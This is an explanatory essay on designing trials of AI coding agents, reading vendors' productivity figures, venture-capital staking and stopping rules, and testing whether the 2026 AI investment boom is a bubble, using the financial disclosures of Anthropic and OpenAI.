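A company can run a trial on work it has to do anyway. Suppose a software company is deciding whether to switch to a new coding agent. Its engineers would refuse to work without AI, so it compares the new agent with the one they already use.

The company first chooses the unit, meaning what it assigns at random. Assigning tasks produces a large sample quickly. But if engineers run several agents at once, they can't say how long one task took, and it may be better to assign each engineer to one agent and count the work they finish in a month. The disadvantage is that one person's tasks tend to resemble each other. If each engineer does *m* tasks and the correlation between them is *r*, then *N* tasks are worth only

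*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With ten engineers, ten tasks each and a correlation of 0.2, the company's 100 tasks are worth about 36.

To compare the speed of two AI agents, a company can have a program randomly pick which agent to use for each task. Before the program picks, engineers should describe the task and forecast its length, and they should agree to finish every task. The company then counts each task under the agent the program picked, even if the engineer used the other one. Otherwise, engineers could make the agent they trust more look slow by giving it the hard tasks.

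The company also chooses what to measure before the trial starts. A good choice is the engineer's total working time on a task, including corrections, until a colleague accepts the result. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, show why corrections matter. They studied 718 firms and found that AI raised coding productivity, but that this gain did not fully carry through to the amount of software the firms produced. With AI agents, colleagues took longer to review code and sent more of it back. A trial that measured only the time until the engineer finished writing the code would miss both effects.

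Shore (2026), in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed*, defines productivity as the value produced divided by the money spent, and points out that a team can quickly build something nobody needs. So besides speed, the company should record what each agent costs and how many faults customers later find.

Finally, the buyer needs a stopping rule. It might decide to compare the results after a fixed number of tasks, and to buy the new agent only if the saving is statistically significant and worth more than the extra cost. If it checks the results five times and stops as soon as they are significant, its chance of finding a difference between two equally good agents rises from 5% to about 14%. It can still agree to stop early for safety, for example if an agent deletes customer data.

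### How many tasks a trial needs

Small trials often miss useful products because tasks vary so much in length. Suppose the standard deviation of the logarithm of task time is 0.8, which means that a fairly long task takes about 2.2 times as long as a typical one. With 50 tasks for each agent, the 95% interval extends this far on either side of the estimate:

1.96 × 0.8 × √(1/50 + 1/50) ≈ 0.31

If the trial finds no difference at all, the interval runs from *e*^(−0.31) to *e*^(0.31), or from about 27% faster to 37% slower. A real 20% time saving is inside that range. The trial would have about a 29% chance of detecting it, so a company that buys only after a significant result would usually reject a useful product.

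A small trial can also mislead a company that gets a significant result. A measured saving must be at least 27% to be significant here, so if the true saving is 20%, every significant result will be too high. An investor who sees only the successful trials would think the product is better than it is.

For an 80% chance of detecting a 20% saving, each agent needs about 200 tasks:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.8² / (ln 0.8)² ≈ 200

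Adjusting for the engineers' forecasts can reduce that number. If the forecasts have a correlation of 0.6 with actual times, as in METR's first trial, the adjustment removes 36% of the variation (0.6²), and about 130 tasks for each agent are enough. A company that can manage only 50 for each agent can still test claims of large time savings, because a trial of that size would almost certainly detect an agent that halves the time.

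### How to read a vendor's figures

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), writing on METR's website, tried to work out what this meant for researchers' total output. If they had spent half their time coding, and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model gives

√8 ≈ 2.8

AI may also use more lines of code to do the same thing. If it uses 1.83 times as many, a figure Kwa considers shaky, the answer falls to about 2.1:

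√(8 / 1.83) ≈ 2.1

Kwa's own central estimate is 2.5, though some colleagues disagree. That is still a large gain, but it is much less than eight.

A buyer or investor can put these questions to any company that offers such a figure:

- What is the comparison? A product can be much faster than working without AI and no faster than the tool a customer already has.
- Who chose the users and tasks? Enthusiastic volunteers may have done well anyway.
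- Could the number rise without anyone being better off? Epoch AI estimated that 8% of the days that core contributors spent on OpenAI's Codex software in spring 2026 produced work that would take an engineer over 24 hours without AI. It calls this an upper bound on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less.
- Who counts as a user? Anthropic divided its code by the number of active contributors, so the average could change if salespeople started to write code.
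- Which version did the company test, and when?
- Did it choose the outcome before seeing the results? A company that measures twenty things can usually find one that improved.
- How wide is the range of plausible answers? METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.
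- Who controls the data? METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. That is a plausible reason, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see.

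## Deciding how much to stake

Many venture investors would object that careful forecasting matters less to them than to other people, because returns follow a power law and they plan to be wrong most of the time. In *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) found this pattern among American startups that first raised venture capital between 1985 and 2009. About 55% lost money for their investors, and the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of the total returns.

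### Why accuracy matters when most investments fail

Suppose each investment pays 30 times the stake or nothing. The investor breaks even if one in thirty succeeds. For a fund that puts equal amounts into thirty companies, whose results are independent, the possibilities include:

| Chance that each succeeds | Average return per dollar | Chance that all thirty fail |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.60 | 55% |
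| 3.3% | $1.00 | 36% |
| 10% | $3.00 | 4% |

On average, an investor who is wrong 90% of the time triples their money, and one who is wrong 98% of the time loses 40% of it. Both could truthfully say that they depend on rare winners. It can take years to tell them apart, because even the second investor's fund has a 45% chance of at least one winner, and one winner returns everything the fund invested.

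Chances this small are hard to judge. Kerr and colleagues obtained the scores partners at one successful venture firm gave each company when the firm first invested. The correlation between the scores and the eventual returns was only 0.1. The data covered only companies the firm backed, so the partners may still have been good at turning down bad ones, and other studies suggest that some bad investments are predictable. But the low correlation is a reason not to stake far more on a favourite than on other investments.

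The winners also don't always return enough to beat a cheap alternative. *Venture Capital as Portfolios of Compound Options* (Hillenbrand and Stafford, 2025) compared venture funds with borrowing money to invest in the technology-heavy Nasdaq-100 index, with the amount of borrowing set to match how strongly startups rise and fall with the market. Funds from before 2000 did as well as this alternative or slightly better, but the funds started in every year since have done worse on average. A fund can trail a leveraged index and still make money, and the average hides the few investors who make most of the profits. Still, an ordinary fund can't cite the power law as proof that its strategy works.

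### One bet or thirty

A product leader usually makes fewer bets than a fund. If each bet has a 10% chance of success, the fund in the example has a 4% chance of losing everything. A product leader who puts the same money into one project at those odds has a 90% chance of losing it all, although the average return is the same.

The Kelly criterion is a standard rule for how much to stake. It maximises the long-run growth of money that somebody bets repeatedly. If a bet pays *M* times the stake with probability *p*, and otherwise nothing, the share of one's money to stake is

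(*Mp* − 1) / (*M* − 1)

For the investment that pays 30 times, a 10% chance of success justifies staking about 6.9%, a 5% chance justifies 1.7%, and a 2% chance justifies nothing. An investor who estimates the chance at 10% when it is really 5% therefore stakes four times as much as they should. The rule is only a rough guide for venture funds, which make many bets at once and pay out their winnings instead of reinvesting them. People who are unsure of their probabilities often stake less than the amount the rule gives.

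Even a project with a 60% chance of tripling the money would justify staking only 40% of a company's resources. If the project costs more than that, the product leader could look for a partner, build a smaller version, or pay for a test first.

### Buying information in stages

Kerr and colleagues give an example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. It is worth $100 on average, so an investor should refuse it. Now suppose that a test has a 10% chance of a good result. After a good result the project has a 10% chance of success, and after a bad one it has none. An investor who sees a good result can expect a profit of

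0.10 × $10,000 − $110 = $890

This happens one time in ten, so the test is worth up to $89. The project still has a 1% chance of success overall, but the investor can now discover most of the failures without paying $110.

All of this value depends on stopping after a bad result. If the test costs $50, the investor gains $39 on average. But an investor who carries on after half of the bad results will waste, on average,

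0.9 × 0.5 × $110 = $49.50

That is more than the whole gain. Guler found that venture firms became less likely to stop investing as they took part in more rounds, so the danger is realistic.

Funding rounds can work as tests of this kind. Among the 38,796 American startups in Hillenbrand and Stafford's data, those that went public had raised a median of three rounds, and those that investors wrote off had raised a median of one. The median first round was $4.5 million and the median third round was $12.5 million, so investors saved their larger payments for companies that had survived the earlier stages. The difference in the number of rounds may be less reliable than it looks, because about 96% of the companies that Hillenbrand and Stafford counted as write-offs had no recorded outcome.

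Staging suits some technologies better than others. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, found that as early experiments became cheaper, innovation shifted towards ideas that investors could test quickly and away from complex technologies, whose first experiments cost more and reveal less. A new way to produce renewable energy, for example, may need a large plant before anyone knows whether it can make money. An investor who funds only ideas that a small test can settle will miss companies developing this kind of technology.

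### Writing the stopping rule

A stopping rule is a result, agreed in advance, that ends a project or its funding. An investor might put $1 million into a company that sells AI to hospitals, to pay for trials at six hospitals, and agree to invest no more unless at least three of them sign paid contracts within a year. The deadline has to allow enough time for customers to buy. If hospitals normally take nine months, a six-month deadline would end funding for good companies as well as bad ones.

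A premortem can help a team decide what to put in the rule. Each team member imagines that the project has already failed and writes down why. In a 2007 article promoting the method, the psychologist Gary Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the original research found only that people gave about 30% more reasons, and did not check whether those reasons were good.

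Collins calls the research on premortems "thin", but describes one encouraging experiment. Gallop and Bischoff randomly assigned 101 experienced managers and engineers to small teams and gave them a plan to fit a new fuse to a torpedo. Compared with teams that used ordinary brainstorming, premortem teams found more risks that expert judges considered both creative and plausible. They were also better at spotting the surprises that had occurred in the real project.

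Other results are less encouraging. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 people, who mostly predicted sports results or set themselves health goals. Premortems lowered their confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But the exercise also led people to blame possible failures on luck and other things outside their control, and did not affect whether they acted to improve their results. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams that each listed about 18 reasons their game might fail. Many of the reasons concerned the game's complexity, yet few teams simplified their plans.

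Premortems therefore seem better at producing doubts than at changing decisions. None of these studies measured whether investors who use premortems earn more. An investor can at least turn the most likely reasons for failure into stopping rules, so that somebody has to act on them. If several people write "hospitals took too long to buy", the rule should include a deadline for signing the first contract.

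### Who should decide to stop

*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* describes experiments with senior executives who had to decide whether to drop a failing product. Neither better information nor rules they had set for themselves at launch did much to help them stop. Committing them in advance to a rule that was already fixed worked better, and bringing in a new person to make the decision worked slightly better still. Every method left some bias towards carrying on.

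This suggests that the partner who champions a company should not write its stopping rule alone. But *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* (Boulding, Guha and Staelin, 2017) found that the original decision maker can be the better judge. When people saw a project from the start as a series of options to continue or stop, those who had made the first decision took later bad news more seriously and were less likely to persist. A firm that truly treats each round as a new decision may not need to replace anyone. It is hard to know how far either result applies to a partner who has defended a company for five years, because an experiment can't easily reproduce what that person has at stake.

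Outside investors provide another check. Rhodes-Kropf (2015), in *Inside Rounds and VC Returns*, reports that when only existing investors took part in a company's next round, the company was more likely to fail, less likely to go public, and returned less.

When outside investors refuse to fund a company, that is useful evidence about it. But these findings don't show that recruiting an outside investor improves a company's prospects, since weak companies have more trouble attracting one. The reliability of a rule like "stop unless a new investor joins" also depends on the market, because a weak company may easily pass in a boom and a good one may fail in a crash.

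### Startups funded in hot markets

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, followed 12,285 American startups that first raised money between 1985 and 2004. They compared those funded when venture investors were especially active with the rest:

| | Active periods | Less active periods |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 32% | 18% |
| Went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value of those that went public | $376 million | $200 million |
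| Average patents of those that went public, from the three years after first funding | 6.5 | 5.4 |

If we count only companies that went public, the average value created per startup funded was higher in active periods, despite the extra failures:

Active periods: 0.10 × $376 million = $37.6 million

Less active periods: 0.13 × $200 million = $26 million

Dotcom share prices account for some of this gap, but a smaller difference remained when Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared companies that went public in the same year. Being funded in a fairly busy quarter rather than a fairly quiet one raised a company's chance of failure from 20% to 35%, and added $54 million to the value of a company that went public.

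A high failure rate after a boom doesn't prove that investors were careless, because they may have knowingly taken larger risks. The same investors funded riskier startups when the market was booming. To test whether extra money caused this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at periods one to two years after buyout funds, which buy established companies, had raised a lot. Pension funds and similar investors often put more money into buyouts and venture capital at the same time, whatever new technologies are available, so the extra venture money in these periods probably wasn't just a response to better ideas. Investors still funded riskier startups in these periods, which is fairly good evidence that plentiful money leads them to try riskier ideas.

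Startups backed by less experienced investors also failed more often in hot markets, but their successes were not measurably larger. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suspect that only experienced investors made money on the riskier bets, though they lacked the data to calculate returns. Investors also pay more in a boom. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2021) cites a finding that doubling the money committed to venture funds raised startup valuations by 7–20%. At a 20% higher price, an investment that would have paid 30 times the stake pays 25 times, and the chance of success it needs to break even rises from 3.3% to 4%.

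### The argument that bubbles are useful

Some people go further and argue that society needs bubbles. The economist Carlota Perez argued in 2002 that each technological revolution since the eighteenth century brought a speculative frenzy. In her account, speculators fund new infrastructure, such as railways, and after the frenzy ends in a crash, the rest of the economy learns to use what they built. William Janeway, a venture investor and economist, accepts waste as part of innovation because nobody knows in advance which experiments will work. He thinks speculators fund experiments that more cautious investors would refuse.

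AI investors made similar arguments in 2025. Steve Jang of Kindred Ventures said that "bubbles are good for innovation" because they attract talented people and the money to fund them (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Top AI investors say maybe it’s a bubble*). Jim Adler of Toyota Ventures compared a hype cycle to a driver who floors the accelerator to reach 60 miles an hour, overshoots and then brakes. Adler said it "finds the answer as fast as possible" (Garfinkle, 2025, *‘Hype cycles are good’*).

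In *Financing Risk and Innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe one way this could work. A startup has to raise several rounds, so its first investors must guess whether anyone will fund the later ones. Suppose a company would have a 10% chance of paying 30 times the stake if it could raise three more rounds. In a boom, the chance that money is available for each round might be 90%, and in a quiet market 60%. The average return per dollar is then:

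Boom: 3 × 0.9³ ≈ $2.19

Quiet market: 3 × 0.6³ ≈ $0.65

The same company is a good investment in a hot market and a bad one in a cold market. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf propose that extremely novel technologies may therefore need hot markets. But lasers and insulin became very useful without one, so not every important technology does.

### Who pays for a bubble

Jang considers it a "good signal" that engineers are leaving companies such as Google and Meta to found startups. Whether it is one depends on what they would otherwise have done. An engineer who joins the thirtieth company with the same idea is unavailable to work on a different problem, and the value of that lost work is very hard to measure. Jang also expects "a lot of heartbreak" among robotics startups that built their products around primitive AI models.

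Booms can also reduce funding for other fields. Janeway and colleagues cite Townsend's finding that after the dotcom crash, venture firms with more money in information technology were more likely to stop funding companies in unrelated fields such as biotechnology. They also cite a study that links the growth of very large late funding rounds since 2014 to a fall in the number of startups getting early funding. If a few investors put huge sums into the apparent leaders, there may be less reason to try alternatives.

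Many of the people who bear the losses did not choose the risk. American pension funds have invested in venture capital on a large scale since the government clarified its rules in 1979, and their members seldom have a say. But pension funds can also gain from a bubble at other people's expense. In the third quarter of 1999, venture funds paid out under $4 billion to their partners. Two quarters later, around the market's peak, they paid out over $20 billion. Limited partners, such as pension funds, shared in those payouts, while people who bought technology shares at that time soon lost much of their money.

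A bubble could therefore benefit society and still be a bad investment for most of the people who pay for it. Adler's advice to investors is "just don't buy at the top." To follow it, investors would have to know when prices have peaked, which is much harder than knowing that a technology will eventually be useful.

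## The AI investment boom of 2026 under these tests

Companies and lenders have bet trillions of dollars that spending on AI will earn back its cost. That bet combines four claims that people usually argue about as one: AI is powerful, its customers gain from it, the companies selling it will profit, and future income will justify today's share prices and debts.

Any of these can be true while the next is false. Suppose a task is worth $10 to a customer and costs an AI company $2 to run. If only one company can do it, that company might charge $8 and keep $6. If three can do it equally well, competition might push the price down to about $2. The customer then comes out about $8 ahead, and the sellers have nothing left to pay for developing their models. Even a profitable seller is a bad investment if its shares cost too much.

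### What AI can do and what it costs

There is little doubt left that AI is powerful. In May 2025, The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025) reported that the scientist and writer Gary Marcus thought generative AI too flawed to be transformative. An essay in Fortune (2025) pointed to signs that the "pure scaling of data and compute" might be hitting a wall. Progress continued, and by November 2026 AI had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The essay may still be right about pure scaling, since AI companies also changed how they train their models.

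AI is also getting much cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. On one test of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75% fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. Customers who always buy the newest model may save much less, because these figures track the cost of matching an older model's performance.

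The case is weaker on reliability. When Epoch AI tested models on its own work, none met its standard for an employee. Several early testers also publicly criticised OpenAI's GPT-6.2 after its release in November.

### What customers gain

A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, and that this share had not grown.

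The flat 37% is one of the sceptics' best figures, but the share would still be 37% even if every company in that group doubled its gains. Competition may also force companies to pass their savings on to customers, which helps people without raising profits. On the other hand, executives may overestimate AI's effect, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did.

Customers' spending is probably better evidence than their statements. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) explains that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can leave with little or no notice. Those customers could have cut their spending, but as a group they greatly increased it.

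Companies can overspend for a while, though. In *OpenAI的“WeWork时刻”来了？*, 张 describes a debate about "tokenmaxxing", or using as much AI as possible in the hope of becoming more productive. Early in 2026, an Uber executive said the company had already used up the year's budget for AI agents. The head of another company found it hard to link faster coding to new features for customers.

Optimists reply that companies have to reorganise their work before a new technology makes them more productive, so measured productivity can fall before it rises. This happened with electricity. But like the claim that "it is only in the trough", this argument can be tested only if optimists give a date by which the gains should appear.

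### Whether the sellers will profit

Anthropic published its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. The loss included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, without which the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge that arose because notes convertible into its shares had become more valuable.

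According to Kahn's figures, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and spent $2.4 billion, or about 15 cents of each dollar, on serving customers. It spent another $9.7 billion, about 60 cents of each dollar, on computing and infrastructure to develop future models. The company says it earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing, but it earned only $1.35 for each dollar of these two costs alone. Its ratio presumably leaves out some of this spending or covers a different period. Anthropic's future profits depend heavily on whether it can ever spend less on development without losing customers to a rival with a better model.

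Anthropic has also committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion of this is due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate ($68 billion). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes another $150–175 billion in estimated computing payments.

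The company can pay next year's bills, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit before the share sale. Whether it can pay in later years depends on growth. If the $895.4 billion fell due evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe about $90 billion a year, which it could not afford at its present size. But one more quarter of 47% growth, the rate it has just reported, would raise its yearly revenue to about $100 billion.

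Growth can stop suddenly, as it did at OpenAI. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that the company's revenue grew 50% between the second and third quarters. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that revenue then stayed at an annualised rate of about $50 billion for two months. OpenAI is a private company, so most of these figures come from leaks, and the company would not tell Forlini how it calculates the annualised rate.

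OpenAI's losses are also much larger than Anthropic's. Landymore puts OpenAI's operating loss last quarter at $13.5 billion. The company expects to use $45 billion in cash this year and has $750 billion in computing commitments through 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). A source told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If most of that is cash, OpenAI could keep using cash at this rate for almost three years.

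### Whether income will justify the prices and debts

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, warns that the financing of AI is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and that trouble in one part of the financial system is becoming more likely to spread. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. The Bank estimates that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion.

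In "circular" financing, a chipmaker might, for example, invest $10 billion in a company that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker then reports $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid for any AI. The chips may still earn back their cost later, but the sales are poor evidence of demand and would stop if the chipmaker stopped investing.

The Bank also found that AI investment had supported economic growth and that November's falls in share prices had little effect on other markets. It warns about what could happen in a more severe shock but does not predict one.

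*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, the 2026 study that applies several definitions of a bubble to AI, gives a simple test of whether the equipment pays for itself. Each year's AI revenue has to be at least

capital spending / *L* + running costs + *r* × *K*

where *L* is the equipment's useful life in years, *K* is the money invested and *r* is the return that investors require. The study cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of $765 billion in AI-related capital spending for 2026. If investors want 10% a year on the full amount, that one year's spending requires:

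| Useful life | Yearly revenue needed, before running costs |
|---|---|
| 3 years | $332 billion |
| 5 years | $230 billion |
| 8 years | $172 billion |

Anthropic and OpenAI together bring in about $118 billion a year. Comparing the spending with this revenue alone is incomplete, because cloud companies also sell AI to other customers and use it in their own products, and some of the new equipment is not running yet. But the spending seems to depend on revenue that does not exist yet, and next year's spending will need even more revenue. INET, an economics research institute, quotes a JP Morgan projection that data centres will need about $700 billion in funding in 2026 and more than $1.4 trillion in 2030, and that current markets will not be able to supply the 2030 amount.

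The base rate of success depends on which earlier investments AI is compared with, so it doesn't settle whether the boom will pay off. Telephone companies laid too much fibre-optic cable in the 1990s, and it became useful too late for many of the people who had paid for it. Cloud computing also required enormous spending, but it has earned steady profits.

### The optimists' case

Optimists can argue that Anthropic lost money because demand exceeded its computing capacity. To meet that demand, it bought computing power at short notice, which costs significantly more than buying it under long-term contracts. The $895 billion in commitments should replace this capacity with cheaper capacity. Customers already pay far more than it costs to serve them.

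Falling costs could help sellers too. A company that cuts its prices 13-fold needs 13 times as much use to earn the same revenue, but many tasks that are too expensive to automate today would become worth automating. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still grew by $5.4 billion, so price competition took away only about a tenth of the growth. Only 16% of American employees use AI every day, so use could still grow a lot.

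### Marcus's case

*The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) argues that because AI companies use similar methods and data, none can keep a technical lead, and they have to compete on price while each new generation of models costs more to train. It cites a report that one family of Claude models cost $10 billion to develop.

Suppose such a family earned $1.5 billion a month after running costs while it was the best available, and almost nothing afterwards. It would have to stay ahead for nearly seven months to recover that cost. A company that skipped a generation to save money would lose its customers. On this argument, AI could be extremely useful and its sellers could still make very little profit.

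Anthropic's low cost of serving customers is only partly reassuring, because its prices could fall a long way before reaching that cost. If it had charged half as much in the first half of 2026 and customers had used the same amount, its revenue would have been $8.1 billion, less than the $9.7 billion it spent on computing and infrastructure for research.

Marcus also thinks many companies depend on Nvidia's money. He expects Nvidia's interim chief executive to invest less in its customers, which could leave some of them unable to pay their debts.

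Marcus's claim about reliability is less convincing. He has written that the economics of these models "don't make sense, and never will", because the systems lack an internal model of the world and so cannot be reliable. But customers already pay tens of billions of dollars for unreliable models, and because he says "never", there is no date on which to check his prediction.

### How their earlier predictions turned out

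In August 2023, Marcus wrote in *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?* that generative AI revenue "isn't there yet, and might never come." Rumours at the time put it in the hundreds of millions of dollars. If it was $500 million, Anthropic and OpenAI alone now earn more than 200 times as much. Marcus allowed that revenue might grow 1,000-fold, so almost no outcome could have contradicted his forecast, but a reader who took the essay as a reason to expect little revenue would have been badly wrong.

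His predictions about competition did much better. He expected OpenAI to lose its lead, prices to fall and profits to be scarce. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), and by June OpenAI was considering large price cuts. He gave no probabilities or dates, so we can't score these predictions, but they were more specific than most.

Marcus has had more trouble with timing, and admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. In *Game over, man?*, Marcus (2026) points out that Oracle's shares had fallen about 61% since he called the excitement over its deal with OpenAI "peak bubble" in September 2025. He also wrote on November 16 that it looked like "game over for the current AI bubble." Three days later Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. By December 4 its shares had risen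 45%, which implies a value of about $2.2 trillion. But that day Nvidia's shares fell 8%, and those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12%. A few weeks of share prices can't show whether there was a bubble or whether it had burst.

OpenAI's own forecasts have done badly. In October it expected annualised revenue of at least $70 billion by the end of the year, Huxiu reports, and meeting that forecast would require 40% growth in December. It also expects to use up 80% more cash this year than it planned in January. *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?* (Marcus, 2026) notes that OpenAI had already cut a revenue forecast by $20 billion by early October. But optimists were right that customers would spend far more on AI, and even their forecasts in the survey from late 2024 were too low.

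One bad product launch is weak evidence about the whole industry. In August 2025, *'It's almost tragic'* (Lichtenberg, 2025) described a backlash that seemed to vindicate Marcus, after the poor reception of GPT-5 and the report that 95% of AI pilots were failing. Anthropic's quarterly revenue then grew twelvefold in a year. The disappointing reception of GPT-6.2 may matter as little as GPT-5's did, or OpenAI may have lost customers for good.

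### What the bubble tests can show

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* proposes five checks for each part of the AI business, from chips to applications. An analyst would measure how much a company depends on AI, estimate what its future income is worth, test its price movements, measure the excitement around it, and work out whether its capital spending can pay for itself.

The valuation check compares the price *P* with an estimate of fundamental value *F*:

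ln(*P* / *F*)

A share that costs $150 and is worth $100 scores 0.41, which suggests it is overpriced. But if plausible estimates of its value run from $80 to $200, the score could be anywhere from 0.63 to −0.29, and a negative score means the share is underpriced. A range that wide would be unsurprising for a young AI company.

The price check looks for explosive growth. In simplified form, it estimates

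change in price = *a* + *b* × previous price + noise

In an ordinary market *b* is about zero, because today's price doesn't help predict how much it will change tomorrow. If *b* is clearly positive, the price rises faster the higher it gets. The analyst repeats the calculation over many periods to find out when this began. But a company's income can also grow explosively. A business whose price and revenue both rose twelvefold in a year might well fail this test even if investors had valued it correctly throughout.

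The study describes AI as "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics." It finds the strongest support for the prices of the leading chip and infrastructure companies, and the most cause for concern in private model developers, applications with thin profits and speculative data centres. This is a sensible reading of the evidence up to May 2026, but it is a judgement, because the study does not run its own tests. The study also cites research by Greenwood and colleagues showing that sharp rises in an industry's share prices make a crash more likely but don't necessarily mean lower returns on average. An investor who correctly expects a crash could therefore still lose out by not investing.

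Chelikavada and Bennett (2025) looked for warning signs of financial bubbles in research papers, in *Examining the Relationship between Scientific Publishing Activity and Hype-Driven Financial Bubbles*. They started with influential papers, such as early ones on the World Wide Web and the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, and followed the citations outwards. For each year, they mapped which scientists cited each other and how closely connected they were. They combined this with monthly share indices and data on new stock market listings, and tested whether patterns from 1994–2001 could predict what happened in 2017–2024.

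The dotcom patterns did not reliably predict the AI market, although some AI researchers' influence followed a similar pattern. Chelikavada and Bennett conclude that AI is either a new kind of bubble or not a bubble. The data cannot distinguish these possibilities, because we would expect a poor match in either case, and we can't tell from one earlier boom which of its features are common to bubbles and which were peculiar to the 1990s. The data also end in 2024, before most of the spending in dispute.

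### Forecasts that would separate the two sides

Optimists and sceptics should score differently on the forecasts below. The probabilities are invented, and people on each side should replace them with their own before the outcomes are known.

| Forecast | What it tests | Optimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey's 2027 survey finds that at least 45% of companies report an effect on operating profit (void if the question changes) | Customers' gains | 60% | 25% |
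| Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2027 is at least $34 billion, double the 2026 figure | Demand despite price competition | 75% | 30% |
| Anthropic's accounts for 2027 show an operating profit, without adjustments | Sellers' profits | 75% | 20% |
| OpenAI's shares are trading on a stock exchange by December 31, 2027 | Investors' willingness to keep paying | 80% | 40% |
| CoreWeave makes every scheduled debt payment through December 31, 2027 | Whether borrowers can carry their debts | 90% | 60% |

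A recession could make all five forecasts fail together, so five failures would be weaker evidence than they seem. None of the forecasts is about a share price, because prices can fall for reasons unrelated to AI or stay too high for years.

Someone who thinks the two sides equally likely to be right can work out in advance how far each result should move them. If Anthropic reports an operating profit for 2027, the chance that the optimists are right rises from 50% to 79%:

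(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.20) ≈ 0.79

If it reports a loss, that chance falls to 24%. Whether CoreWeave pays its debts on time is a more lopsided test. A year of on-time payments would raise the chance only to 60%, because many sceptics expect them too, while a single missed payment would cut it to 20%.
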